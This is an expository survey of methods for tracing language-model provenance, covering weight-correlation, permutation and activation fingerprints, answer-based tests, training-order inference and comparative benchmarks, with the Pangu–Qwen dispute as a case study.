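In July 2025 a group calling itself Honest AGI made a similar accusation against Huawei. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) argued in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that Huawei had built Pangu Pro MoE by upcycling Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. Upcycling means turning an ordinary model into a mixture of experts and training it further.

Their method uses the attention part of each layer, which relates the words of a text to one another. It works like this:

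1. Take the four main attention matrices (tables of weights known as query, key, value and output) from every layer.
2. Calculate the standard deviation of the weights in each matrix. This gives four sequences per model, with one number for each layer.
3. Rescale each sequence to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If one model has fewer layers, stretch its sequences to the same length.
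4. Calculate the Pearson correlation between the two models' matching sequences, and average the four results.

For Pangu and Qwen, the correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs in a group of 12 models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Pangu's and Qwen's feed-forward weights, which make up most of the rest of each layer, also followed similar patterns. As a check, Yoon and colleagues examined Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba had openly upcycled from a smaller model, and found that the pattern had survived the upcycling.

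Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied that it had built the model by continuing to train another company's model, and said it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used.

The correlation is much more informative than Ko's cosine similarity, because the method subtracts the averages and the accusers did compare other models. But the method reduces billions of weights to a few dozen numbers per sequence, and neighbouring layers often have similar values. Two sequences that both rise steadily will correlate strongly whatever the reason. For example, (1, 2, 3, 4) and (10, 12, 13, 15) have a correlation of 0.99. If two companies use similar architectures and training methods, their models could show the same broad trend from the first layer to the last.

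The group's own data give some support to this explanation. Correlations between different Qwen models ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, and a few were close to the Pangu figure. Twelve models also form only 66 pairs, too few to show how often an unrelated pair would exceed 0.92.

Other researchers have since tried the method on more models. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, compared more than 110 pairs and sorted them into three groups: models with separate origins, models of different sizes from the same series, and models built on the same base. The Pangu accusers' method gave high scores to pairs with a shared base, as it should. But the scores for the other two groups overlapped considerably. (Chen and colleagues rescaled all the scores, so theirs can't be compared directly with 0.927.)

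Chen and colleagues' own method correlates the total size of the weights in each layer. When the weights in a matrix average about zero, this is practically the same quantity as the standard deviation, but their method also includes the feed-forward matrices. They found that models from the same series, which share an architecture and a training process but differ in size, usually score higher than models with separate origins. A high correlation can therefore reflect how developers trained a model as well as which weights they started from, although pairs with a shared base scored highest.

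Some evidence also supports the accusers. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) compares methods on a benchmark, where the standard-deviation method found 99.2% of related pairs at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones. The similarity between Pangu and Qwen is unusual enough to deserve an explanation, but it does not prove that Huawei used Qwen's weights, and the dispute remains unresolved.

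### Shuffled copies as a baseline

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) create a baseline for a pair of models without training any new ones. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units. A unit uses its incoming weights to calculate one number, which it passes on through its outgoing weights. The order of the units doesn't affect the result. Suppose one unit has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, and a second has an incoming weight of 5 and an outgoing weight of 1. For an input x, the total is 6x + 5x = 11x, whichever unit comes first.

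Training begins with random weights, so the position each unit ends up in is random. Unit 1 in one model has no particular reason to resemble unit 1 in another model trained from a separate random start. A fine-tuned model, however, keeps its units in the same positions as the matching units in the original model.

Zhu and colleagues turn this into a test of whether models A and B are independent:

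1. Measure the distance between the weights of A and B.
2. Make T copies of A, each with its units in a different random order. Every copy behaves exactly like A.
3. Measure the distance between each copy and B.
4. Count the copies that are at least as close to B as A itself is. If there are k of them, the p-value is (k + 1)/(T + 1).

If the models are independent, A's original order is no more likely than any shuffled order to be the closest to B, so it has a 1 in T + 1 chance of being the closest of the T + 1 versions. The p-value is therefore exact, whatever data the developers trained on. The test assumes that A's training treated all hidden units alike, as the usual training methods do. It assumes nothing about B, so an owner can use it without trusting anything the suspect says about their model.

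With 99 copies, the p-value can't go below 1/100 = 0.01. That might be enough to justify a closer look at one suspect, but it is too weak for scanning a whole hub.

To get smaller p-values without making millions of copies, Zhu and colleagues match the units directly. They pair each unit in A with a similar one in B, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, then check whether the partners are in the same positions. They measure this with Spearman's rank correlation,

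ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (h(h² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between the positions of unit i and its partner, and h is the number of units. If every unit matches the one in the same position, ρ is 1. For independent models the pairing is random, so ρ is close to 0 and statisticians know how much it varies. With 10,000 units, a correlation of only 0.05 would occur by chance about three times in ten million. The researchers then combine the p-values from all the layers into one.

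"Independence Tests for Language Models" tried its tests on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the 7-billion-weight LLaMA architecture. According to the developers' documentation, 69 of the pairs were related, and the tests found all of them. The matching tests gave p-values of about 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest the computer could represent. One of the related models, Llemma, was trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was trained on.

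The three tests classified the original LLaMA and Llama 2 as independent, with p-values of 0.98, 0.60 and 0.25, even though Meta made both. Comparing the models' predictions was less reliable. CodeLlama's next-word predictions were less similar to Llama 2's than the original LLaMA's were, although Meta built CodeLlama from Llama 2.

A matching test also confirmed the Mistral chief executive's statement that the leaked Miqu-70B was retrained from Llama 2. Miqu's p-value against the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 was again about 10⁻³⁰⁸, despite the retraining and quantization, while two other models of the same design had p-values of 0.57 and 0.54.

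To look for false positives in a harder case, the researchers trained two models with the same architecture, method and data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They ran four versions of the test on the pair at each of four points in training. The smallest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is unremarkable among that many results.

### What counts as independent

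Zhu and colleagues call two models independent if they began from separate random weights, so a student model distilled from a teacher's answers is independent of the teacher if it started from its own random weights. A developer accused of stealing weights because their model answers like someone else's could therefore use the test to defend against that accusation, but not against one of distillation.

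The word "distilled" in a model's name can be misleading about where its weights came from. DeepSeek made one of its distilled models by training Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on answers from a DeepSeek model. Because the training started from Llama's weights, a comparison of weights should link the model to Meta, not DeepSeek.

A tiny p-value doesn't show who copied whom, because the result would be much the same if model A came from model B, if B came from A, or if both came from a third model. Many of the 69 related pairs had a common ancestor, such as two separate fine-tunes of Llama 2. An owner who finds a match still has to rule out a common ancestor and show who had the weights first, for example with dated hashes.

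Zhang and Goldstein state that two models also count as related if their developers happened to start from the same random weights. This could occur if both developers used the same public training code and left its random seed (the number that determines the "random" weights) unchanged.

### When a copier changes the order

Anyone who knows about the first test can defeat it by shuffling the units of a copied model. Shuffling requires no training and doesn't change any of the model's answers. The p-value would still limit false accusations against innocent developers, but the test would miss the copy.

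Zhu and colleagues' second test avoids this problem by aligning the units first. In most current language models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, called the gate and the up-projection. The researchers run the same text through both models, pair up the models' units once by their gate values and once by their up-projection values, and check whether the two pairings agree. Suppose a copier has moved units 1, 2 and 3 to positions 3, 1 and 2. Both pairings should show the same rearrangement, because moving a unit's gate without its up-projection would break the model. Between unrelated models, the two pairings should match only by chance.

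This test no longer gives an exact p-value. The researchers only conjecture that nobody can move the two sets of weights separately without changing the model's answers. In practice, the results for 141 independent pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as real p-values would be, while the results for all related pairs were practically zero. This supports treating the results as approximate p-values, but 141 pairs are too few to confirm that a result of one in a billion is that rare.

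In exchange, the test works on models with different architectures and can show which parts match. Zhu and colleagues used it to identify the layers of Llama 3.1-8B from which Meta had made the smaller Llama 3.2 models. They also tried to evade the test by replacing one layer's feed-forward network in a Llama 2 fine-tune with a new one, twice as wide and trained from scratch to imitate the original. They did this separately for each of the model's 32 layers, and the test linked the model to Llama 2 every time.

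Zhang and Goldstein offer another way to handle reordering. They compare the models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token, and look for the rotation that best turns one model's embeddings into the other's. For a straightforward copy, hardly any rotation is necessary. For a shuffled copy, the best rotation is close to a simple reordering, and for unrelated models it is random. If t measures how closely the rotation fits the best reordering and d is the length of each embedding, their p-value is

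p = d! · exp(−t²/2).

The factor d!, the number of possible orders, corrects for having searched all of them for the best fit. With d = 4,096, a perfect fit gives t = 4,096. The formula provides no evidence until t reaches about 245, but at t = 250 the p-value is below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰.

This method works even if the copier changed the tokenizer, because it uses only the tokens that both models have. It needs at least as many shared tokens as there are numbers in each embedding. Solar and GLM share about 80,000 tokens, far more than the 4,096 needed. Zhang and Goldstein warn that some combinations of changes could still escape their method, and their theory does not strictly cover Adam, the most common training algorithm.

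### Fingerprints made from weights

Other methods give a similarity score without a p-value, so users have to learn from experience which scores unrelated models get. HuRef (2024) has two versions. The simpler one calculates the cosine similarity of all the weights in the two models. This works much better than it did for the normalization weights, because most weights in a language model are scattered around zero. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found an average similarity of only 0.034 between unrelated models in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*.

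A copier can lower this score by reordering the units. HuRef's second version therefore compares products of weight matrices. In the attention part of a layer, for example, a reordering P turns the query matrix Q into QP and the key matrix K into KP. Because PPᵀ is the identity matrix, the product QKᵀ doesn't change: QP(KP)ᵀ = QPPᵀKᵀ = QKᵀ. In Tang and colleagues' tests, the second version scored 1.000 after every kind of reordering they tried. Zhu and colleagues describe other ways to evade HuRef by rewriting the weights.

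Long further training also weakens both versions. Tang and colleagues compared Llama 2 with a financial fine-tune trained on 5 million tokens, and both versions gave scores above 0.99. For CodeLlama, which had 500 billion tokens of further training, the simpler version's score fell to 0.53 and the other's to 0.02. Pruning lowers the simpler version's score even more, to 0.03 or less on pruned Llama 2 models. So although a high HuRef score is strong evidence of copying, a low one is weak evidence of independence.

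### Fingerprints made from internal activations

Other researchers run the same text through two models and compare their activations, the numbers that each layer passes on. Activations depend on the weights, but can stay similar when the weights change a good deal.

REEF, published in 2025, gives both models the same 200 questions. For each model, it records the activations after each question and measures the similarity between the activations for every pair of questions. It then compares the two 200-by-200 tables using centered kernel alignment (CKA). The tables are the same size even if the models have different widths, and the order of the units doesn't matter. In Tang and colleagues' tests, REEF scored above 0.99 for every Llama 2 fine-tune, including CodeLlama.

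Unfortunately, REEF also gives unrelated models high scores. One reason is purely statistical. With n questions and d activations per question, the expected CKA of completely random data is roughly

d/(d + n).

With 200 questions and 8,192 activations, the score is 0.976, which matches what Tang and colleagues got using random numbers. A corrected formula reduced it to 0.001.

But the correction did not solve the problem for real models. Seven models with separate origins still had an average similarity of 0.69. When the researchers replaced all the models' weights with random ones, the average fell to 0.46, so much of the similarity must come from training. Models trained on similar text probably represent it in similar ways. Even with the corrected formula, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B was closer to an unrelated model, Qwen2.5-7B, than to its own instruction-following version.

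With the usual threshold of 0.5, REEF wrongly flagged all 672 unrelated pairs in Tang and colleagues' main test. *FNF* (2026), which proposes comparing groups of neurons that activate together, also reports high CKA scores for clearly unrelated models. Yet in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026), REEF identified the right base model for all 48 derivatives tested. These results are compatible because picking the closest of six families is easier than deciding whether a model belongs to any of them, which is what a court or leaderboard usually has to do.

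*AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how a model's attention changes when one word changes the meaning of a prompt. It uses 60 pairs of prompts, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and the same sentence with "always" instead of "never". For each pair, it subtracts one prompt's attention pattern from the other's and summarises the difference in each part of the network with three numbers. It then compares models by CKA, as REEF does. Llama 2's fine-tunes scored at least 0.985 against the original model, and its pruned versions scored at least 0.987. Merged models scored at least 0.95 against the models whose weights they combined.

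The evidence on unrelated models is contradictory. Zhang and colleagues report scores below 0.22 for unrelated architectures, but Tang and colleagues found an average of 0.75, and more than 70% of their unrelated pairs scored above 0.5. The two teams tested different models and may have used different prompts.

AttnDiff's own tests also give some reasons for caution. With a threshold of 0.25, it flagged all 36 related models but also eight of the 33 unrelated ones, a precision of 82%. Zhang and colleagues also count FuseLLM-7B's scores of almost 0.8 against OpenLLaMA and MPT as a success. However, FuseLLM's developers started from Llama 2's weights and used only predictions from OpenLLaMA and MPT. The scores might show that those predictions influenced the model, but they are also close to the average for unrelated models in Tang and colleagues' study.

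Xu and Sheng base their fingerprint on how a model refuses harmful requests. They average its activations for a set of harmful prompts and subtract the average for harmless ones, which removes whatever the two sets have in common. They then scale the result to a standard length and average it over the middle layers to get a single list of numbers, the refusal vector. They compare models by the cosine similarity of these vectors. Unrelated models scored below 0.1. In their largest test, all 76 derivatives matched the right family.

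Quantized models scored at least 0.96 against their originals, fine-tunes between 0.68 and 0.93, and merges between 0.67 and 0.79. A pruned version of Llama 3.1 scored only about 0.3 against other members of its family. Two models altered to stop them refusing requests scored about 0.5, still well above unrelated models.

Xu and Sheng did not test the fingerprint against deliberate attacks. Reordering the activations throughout the model would also reorder the refusal vector, so a copier could probably hide the match without retraining the model.

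Tang and colleagues' own method, TrFP, compares how much each layer changes the activations. If a layer receives a list of numbers with a length of 10 (measured like the length of an arrow) and adds a change of length 2, its relative change is 0.2. For every layer, the method records this figure, its difference from the previous layer's figure, and how far the activations have moved since the start. Reordering a list of numbers doesn't change its length, so shuffling has no effect.

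In its main test, TrFP identified all 98 related pairs and flagged none of the 672 unrelated ones. Its scores averaged nearly 1.00 for fine-tuned models, 0.91 for pruned models, 0.88 for quantized models and 0.81 for merged models, compared with 0.25 for unrelated models. These results are excellent, but they come from the method's designers. AttnDiff's results also looked excellent at first, but it did worse when another team tested it.

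| Method | What it compares | Changes it survives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuRef | Weights, or products of weights | Short fine-tuning; the second version also survives reordering | Long further training and pruning |
| REEF | Activations for the same questions | Fine-tuning, quantization, reordering | High scores for unrelated models |
| AttnDiff | Changes in attention between paired prompts | Fine-tuning, pruning, merging, reordering | Conflicting results on unrelated models |
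| Refusal vectors | Activations for harmful and harmless prompts | Quantization, fine-tuning, merging | Pruning, and probably reordering |
| TrFP | How far each layer moves the activations | Fine-tuning, pruning, quantization, merging, reordering | No p-value, and weaker after merging |

An accuser with both sets of weights has time to run several of these comparisons. Zhang and colleagues estimate that AttnDiff takes about five minutes for a 7-billion-weight model on one consumer graphics card. Running the same comparison on a known derivative and a few unrelated models of similar design would take little longer, and would have kept Ko from having to apologize.

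## Testing a suspect model through its answers

When a company sells a renamed model through an API, outsiders can only query it. An owner who planted secret triggers in the original can test whether the suspect model responds to them. Without a planted mark, or a slip like the model name that gave away Composer 2, the owner has to judge from ordinary answers whether the model is a copy. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) proposes one way to do this but warns that such tests are less reliable than tests on weights because answers vary more.

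### Counting matching words

The simplest test counts how often two models continue a text with the same token. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, do it in five steps:

1. Collect short, unfinished sentences at random, leaving out any with an obvious next word. "To be or not to" is useless because nearly every model will continue it with "be".
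2. Send each sentence to the suspect and to the claimed parent, and record only the first token of each reply.
3. Calculate the match rate, which is the number of matches divided by the number of sentences.
4. Calculate the suspect's match rate with several control models, which do similar work to the claimed parent but cannot be the suspect's ancestors.
5. Check whether the suspect matches the claimed parent significantly more often than it matches each control. The test reports a relationship only if the claimed parent beats every control.

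Here is an example with invented numbers. The university that made Heron suspects that a startup is selling a fine-tuned copy. It sends 1,000 prompts, and the startup's model gives the same next token as Heron on 620 of them. The closest of ten controls matches on 540. The usual test for comparing two proportions gives

z = (0.62 − 0.54) / √(0.58 × 0.42 × 2/1,000) ≈ 3.6,

where 0.58 is the average of the two rates. If the startup's model really matched both models equally often, a gap this large would occur by chance about 1.5 times in 10,000.

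The university has made ten comparisons, which makes it more likely that at least one small p-value will arise by chance. Nikolić and colleagues correct for this with the Holm-Bonferroni method, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10 = 0.005, the next smallest with 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The largest p-value, from the closest control, is 0.00015. This is below even the strictest threshold, so all ten comparisons pass and the test links the startup's model to Heron.

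Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with up to 4 billion weights each. With 3,000 prompts per model, the test found 80–90% of the derivatives, and 90–95% of the parents it picked were correct. In these trials, it chose the parent from a list. When the researchers instead named one suspected parent in advance, almost every positive result was correct, because a false positive would have required a mistaken match with that particular model.

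### Why the controls matter

The p-value in this test is the chance of seeing such a gap if the suspect matched Heron and a control equally often. The exact p-values from weights instead give the chance of the evidence if the two models were unrelated. Inferring ancestry from match rates depends on the controls.

Suppose the university adds an eleventh control, which another laboratory trained from scratch on nearly the same text as Heron. This control matches the startup's model on 610 prompts. The gap shrinks to ten prompts, the p-value rises to about 0.32, and the test no longer detects a relationship. Adding the control prevents a false accusation if the startup only trained on similar text, but it hides the copying if the startup did copy Heron.

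Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found a real pair of models that the test misclassifies. The research group EleutherAI trained two versions of Pythia-1.4B separately, one on a large text collection and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed. The two versions chose the same next token 79.8% of the time, more often than the first version and a real fine-tune of it did (77.1%). Nikolić and colleagues' ten controls agreed with the first version only 49–65% of the time, so the test gave the second version a p-value of about one in 100,000 and would have wrongly identified it as a derivative.

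Such errors are common when the set of controls is small or badly chosen. When Nikolić and colleagues used four controls picked at random, only 55% of the parents named were right for a group of general-purpose models, and under 10% for a more varied group including medical and coding models. Sending more prompts doesn't solve this problem. In the varied group, with all 57 controls, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised the share of derivatives found from 56% to 77%, but the share of claims that were correct fell from 95% to 92%. With more prompts, the test picks up weaker similarities, some unrelated to ancestry.

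### When several relatives are plausible

Picking a single parent can also fail when a model has two. Suppose someone runs Quill, the merge of Heron-Law and Heron-Med, behind an API, and it matches Heron-Law on 660 of 1,000 prompts, Heron-Med on 655 and unrelated models on at most 540. When Nikolić and colleagues' test chooses from a list, the closest candidate has to beat all the others by a significant margin. Heron-Law's five-prompt lead over Heron-Med isn't significant, so the test reports no parent.

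Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, avoid this by returning a set of possible ancestors. Their method starts with a pool of candidates, most of them unrelated to the suspect, and scores how far each one's answers are from the suspect's. It then shuffles the candidates' scores within each prompt many times and counts how often the shuffled data produce a closest candidate that stands out as much as the real one. If this happens at most 5% of the time, the method moves the closest candidate into the set and repeats the test on the rest. It stops when no remaining candidate stands out. For Quill, it should select Heron-Law, then Heron-Med, then Heron if it is in the pool.

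Qiu and colleagues tested 455 models with up to 3 billion weights, using 100,000 prompts. When two of the 50 candidates in the pool were true ancestors, the set contained both in 96% of cases. The average set had 2.1 models, or roughly one unrelated model for every six sets.

The method's stated error rate of 5% limits the chance that the set leaves out a true ancestor, not the chance that it includes an unrelated model. A set containing every candidate would never miss an ancestor. The guarantee also holds only as the number of prompts grows very large, and the proof assumes that the true ancestors are the closest candidates and are all equally far from the suspect. The team found that models resemble their parents more than their grandparents, so real families don't fit the equal-distance assumption well. An unrelated model that trained on the same data as the suspect could also stand out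 from the pool and enter the set. Qiu and colleagues see the set mainly as a shortlist for more resource-intensive checks, which seems the right use for it.

### Hidden instructions and random answers

Whoever runs an API can change a model's answers without changing its weights. They can add a system prompt, a standing instruction that users don't see. They can also change sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, and top-p, which restricts the choice to the most likely tokens.

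An ordinary difference in prompt format can ruin a test that counts matching words. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) repeated Nikolić and colleagues' test on 56 models. When every model received plain text, a related pair scored higher than an unrelated pair 98.8% of the time. When each model received its recommended format (a chat layout for chat models, plain text for base models), the figure fell to 55.6%, barely better than guessing.

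Stemma uses multiple-choice questions, so the wording of the reply matters less. It starts with 3,000 exam questions and keeps 40 that the claimed parent gets wrong, because shared mistakes are more informative than shared right answers. For each question, the parent must firmly choose the same wrong answer whatever the order of the options, and an unrelated model must rarely choose it. The tester asks the suspect each question four times with the options rotated, which makes 160 queries in all. The instruction-following version of Qwen-2.5-7B gave the base model's answer to 39 of the 40 questions, while the separate model Qwen3-1.7B did so for only 10.

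Stemma found 87.8% of related pairs when its threshold was set to flag 1% of unrelated ones. It found 93.5% in a second test that varied system prompts, sampling settings and other deployment features. These figures come from the method's designers and don't cover a provider who deliberately alters the answers to evade the test.

In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025), Hu, Jiang and colleagues search for strings of text that make the claimed parent slightly more likely to produce one randomly chosen word than another, then check whether the strings have the same effect on the suspect. They report almost no false positives across five base models and about 700 derivatives. In the Stemma team's comparison, however, the method scored 51.6%, little better than guessing.

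Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) designed *DistDNA* to account for random sampling. They found that lowering a model's temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 changed its answers slightly more, on average, than switching to another model from the same family, so one answer per prompt is a poor guide to which model is running. DistDNA collects several answers to each prompt, turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares the spread of answers, prompt by prompt, with stored references for known models. It then picks the model with the closest match.

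Repeating each prompt reduces the noise. If R is the number of answers per prompt from both the suspect and the reference, the expected squared distance is

measured distance² = true distance² + (V₁ + V₂)/R,

where V₁ and V₂ measure how much single answers from the two models vary. Four answers per prompt cut the added noise to a quarter of what one answer gives. In a test with 30 models, asking 80 prompts once each identified 92.4% of models, and asking five prompts 16 times each identified 99.8%, for the same number of queries. Both figures used a trained classifier.

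The main test of DistDNA covered 115 models at 36 combinations of temperature and top-p, with 20 prompts and four answers to each. DistDNA named the exact model 81.3% of the time by choosing the closest reference, and 89.9% with a trained classifier. It also identified 86.8% of queries correctly among 86 live commercial APIs, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi.

DistDNA is narrower than the other methods because it identifies a particular checkpoint rather than its ancestors. A customer can use it to check whether a service is running the model it advertises, and an owner can use it to check whether someone is selling an unaltered copy. If the seller has fine-tuned the copy, the references won't include the resulting checkpoint.

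### When the true parent is missing

A method that picks the closest candidate always returns a match, even if the real model isn't on the list. Hu and colleagues measured how often this leads to a false match by testing DistDNA on answers from models it had no references for. DistDNA could return "unknown" if even the closest reference was too far away. With the threshold set to accept about 95% of known models, it still matched 83.5% of the unknown models to a reference. A trained filter reduced this to 52.2%. A stricter setting reduced it to 18.3%, but the filter then also rejected 15.5% of answers from known models.

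Qiu and colleagues suggest using their p-value as a "non-infringement score", where a high value supports a developer who denies copying. The score averaged above 0.85 when the pool of candidate models contained none of the suspect's ancestors. But a developer who copied a model outside the pool would probably get a high score too. So the score shows at most that the suspect doesn't resemble the candidates tested, and it would be unwise to let an accused developer choose them.

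### Traces of the training order

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid control models and candidate lists by using the order in which a model saw its training data. Language models remember recent training text slightly better than older text. Developers usually shuffle the data at random, so two developers who train on the same text will almost certainly use different orders.

The owner takes a random sample of training texts and asks how probable the suspect model finds each one. Some texts are easy for any model to predict, so the owner also measures their probability under an independent reference model. The test calculates the rank correlation between

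log p(suspect) − log p(reference)

and each text's position in the training order. If the suspect has no connection to the owner's training run, the expected correlation is zero and the p-value is exact, even if the suspect trained on all the same text.

The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. If the correlation is 0.01, the p-value is about 0.16 with 10,000 texts and below 10⁻²³ with a million.

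Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, two families of models whose training order is public. They used 100,000 texts of 64 tokens each for Pythia and a million or more for OLMo. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six of the fine-tunes. Six models that had trained on neither Pythia order had p-values above 0.1. The test also distinguished the Pythia-1.4B twins, whose p-values on each other's training order were 0.15 and 0.96. It exposed a labelling mistake in Pythia-2.8B-deduped, which showed no trace of its documented training order but matched the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

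Many APIs don't report probabilities. With these, the owner can send the start of each training text and check whether the reply continues it correctly. A test with 3 million texts and one reply to each gave a p-value of 0.00016 for an unaltered OLMo model. The researchers estimate that a typical test would cost about $180 at the May 2025 prices of GPT-4.1 mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models.

An owner who didn't keep the training order can't use this method. Outsiders can't check the result unless the owner discloses some of the data, although the researchers suggest that revealing the order of the Wikipedia articles alone might be enough.

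| Method | Models tested | Queries per suspect | Success | False positives |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Matching next tokens | More than 600 | 3,000 | Finds 80–90% of derivatives | 5–10% of named parents are wrong |
| Provenance set | 455 | 100,000 | Includes both ancestors in 96% of cases | About one unrelated model per six sets |
| Stemma | 56 | 160 | Finds 88% of related pairs | 1% of unrelated pairs |
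| DistDNA | 115 | 80 | Names the exact model 81% of the time | Accepts 18–84% of models missing from its references |
| Training order | More than 40 fine-tunes | 100,000 or more | p-value of 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six | Set by the chosen p-value |

The provenance-set figures are for 50 candidates with two true ancestors. DistDNA's false positives come from a separate, smaller test.

### Copied weights or copied answers

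Even a perfect comparison of answers can't always tell a copied model from a distilled one. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) measured this with an ownership test called PROSE, which counts distinctive responses to 100 questions and reports a match if there are more than 22. Student models learned from 1,000 examples of a teacher's answers. A student gave the distinctive response to none of 100 maths questions when its examples included no maths, 57 when they included 50 school maths problems, and 78 when they included 100. Fifty maths answers, which anyone could collect from an API in minutes, were therefore enough for a distilled model to pass as the owner's.

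Some researchers count this as a success because they also want to catch distillation. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) treats altering a model's weights and distilling its answers as two ways of deriving one model from another. The related models in Stemma's tests also include distilled ones. An owner who reads "derived" as "copied" could wrongly accuse someone who only distilled the model of taking its files.

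A model's weights and answers can also come from different sources. A test of the answers from DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama might point to Meta, DeepSeek or both.

The training-order test handles shared data well, but it doesn't strictly rule out distillation, because a student trained on a model's output isn't independent of that model's training run. Kuditipudi and colleagues detected a trace of the training order in 6.4 million tokens of text from a Pythia model, with a median p-value of 0.002. The trace would probably be much fainter in a student than in a fine-tuned copy, but a small p-value alone doesn't show which one the suspect is.

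DistDNA's developers say that similar responses alone do not prove that someone copied weights, broke a licence or built on a particular ancestor. They call for documents or evidence from the weights, and for a way to contest the accusation. Usually only the accused developer can supply that evidence, and they could do so without publishing the model by letting an independent examiner compare the weights in private.

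## How detection methods fare in benchmarks and under attack

Most published success rates for watermarks and fingerprints come from the methods' own designers, who choose the test models and often the detection threshold. Benchmarks that run several methods on the same models give a fairer comparison, and in them tests on a model's weights do well while tests on its answers often do badly. But benchmarks rarely include a copier who tries to avoid detection or an accuser who lies, and many methods fail against one or the other.

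### Eight methods on the same models

In *SoK*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on language model fingerprints and built a benchmark called LeaFBench. It starts from seven base models in the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and TinyLlama families, with 1.1 to 14 billion weights each. Derivatives and different deployment set-ups bring the total to 149 models, which cover 13 techniques, including fine-tuning, quantization, merging and hidden system prompts. The researchers compared each of 13 source models with all 149, making 1,937 pairs.

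The table gives two results for each method. AUC is the chance that a random related pair gets a higher score than a random unrelated pair, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows how many related pairs the method finds when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 1% of unrelated ones.

| Method | What it examines | AUC | Related pairs found |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Standard deviations | Attention weights | 0.995 | 99% |
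| HuRef | Products of weights | 0.994 | 94% |
| REEF | Activations | 0.896 | 63% |
| Gradient | How training would change the weights | 0.798 | 37% |
| TRAP | Answers to specially built prompts | 0.712 | 23% |
| MET | Spread of answers | 0.654 | 36% |
| LLMmap | Answers to hand-picked questions | 0.632 | 25% |
| SEF | Average meaning of answers | 0.581 | 28% |

The leading method on LeaFBench is the one Huawei's accusers used in the Pangu dispute. Its success does not settle that dispute, because the accusers alleged upcycling and LeaFBench has no upcycled models. The benchmark's unrelated pairs also come from only seven base models, so they give little evidence of how often two new families would match by chance.

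Answer-based methods scored poorly partly because of what they were designed to detect. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) notes that TRAP was designed to recognise one exact model, so it misses fine-tuned and quantized versions. Answer-based methods did better when the source model could follow instructions. TRAP's AUC was 0.889 for the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-14B but 0.504 for the base version, whose answers are less predictable.

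Newer methods may have closed some of the gap. Stemma's 88%, at the same 1% false positive rate, is far above the answer-based results in the table, but Zhang and colleagues measured it on their own benchmark, which uses a different set of models. Three Qwen-based groups in that benchmark make the test harder because they have similar designs and training but separate origins.

### Why scores from separate papers don't compare

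Each team tests its method on different changes to a model, so a method can score 100% because its designers left out the changes that would have defeated it. Shao and colleagues found that TRAP's designers had tested no fine-tuned models, HuRef's had tested no quantized ones, and those who accused Pangu had tested neither quantized nor merged ones.

The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. TRAP has a higher AUC than MET, but MET finds more related pairs at a 1% false positive rate, and that measure matters more to someone making an accusation. Plain accuracy is even less informative. With seven families of roughly equal size, at most about one pair in seven is related, so a program that always answered "unrelated" would be right about 86% of the time, compared with 89% for MET and 84% for LLMmap.

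The same method can give the same pair of models very different similarity scores depending on the input texts. In *SELF*, Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) used REEF to compare Llama 2 with seven unrelated models. The similarities were between 0.19 and 0.24 when the inputs were questions from a test of truthfulness, and between 0.59 and 0.68 when they were sentences from film reviews. At REEF's usual threshold of 0.5, all seven models would be cleared using the questions but wrongly flagged using the film reviews. This may partly explain why other studies of REEF disagree so sharply.

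### A baseline that uses mistakes

Researchers have compared fingerprints for image classifiers more thoroughly. In *Queries, Representation & Detection*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) divided each method into how it chooses queries, how it summarises the answers and how it decides whether two summaries match. They recombined these parts from four existing methods into about 100 new ones. They also added a very simple baseline, which gives the suspect model images that the owner's model gets wrong and checks whether the suspect model makes the same mistakes.

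On two existing benchmarks, the baseline roughly matched the best published methods, and on a set of flower pictures it beat them. The reason is the same one that made the shared errors on bamboo characters so informative. Let δ be the share of all images on which two models disagree, α the accuracy of the owner's model and α′ the accuracy of the suspect. On images that the owner's model gets wrong, the two models disagree at least

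(δ − (1 − α′)) / (1 − α)

of the time. If both models are 90% accurate and disagree on 15% of images, this is (0.15 − 0.10)/0.10, or 50%. A random image would separate them only 15% of the time. An exact copy never disagrees, while an unrelated model would match on ten independently chosen mistakes less than once in a thousand tries.

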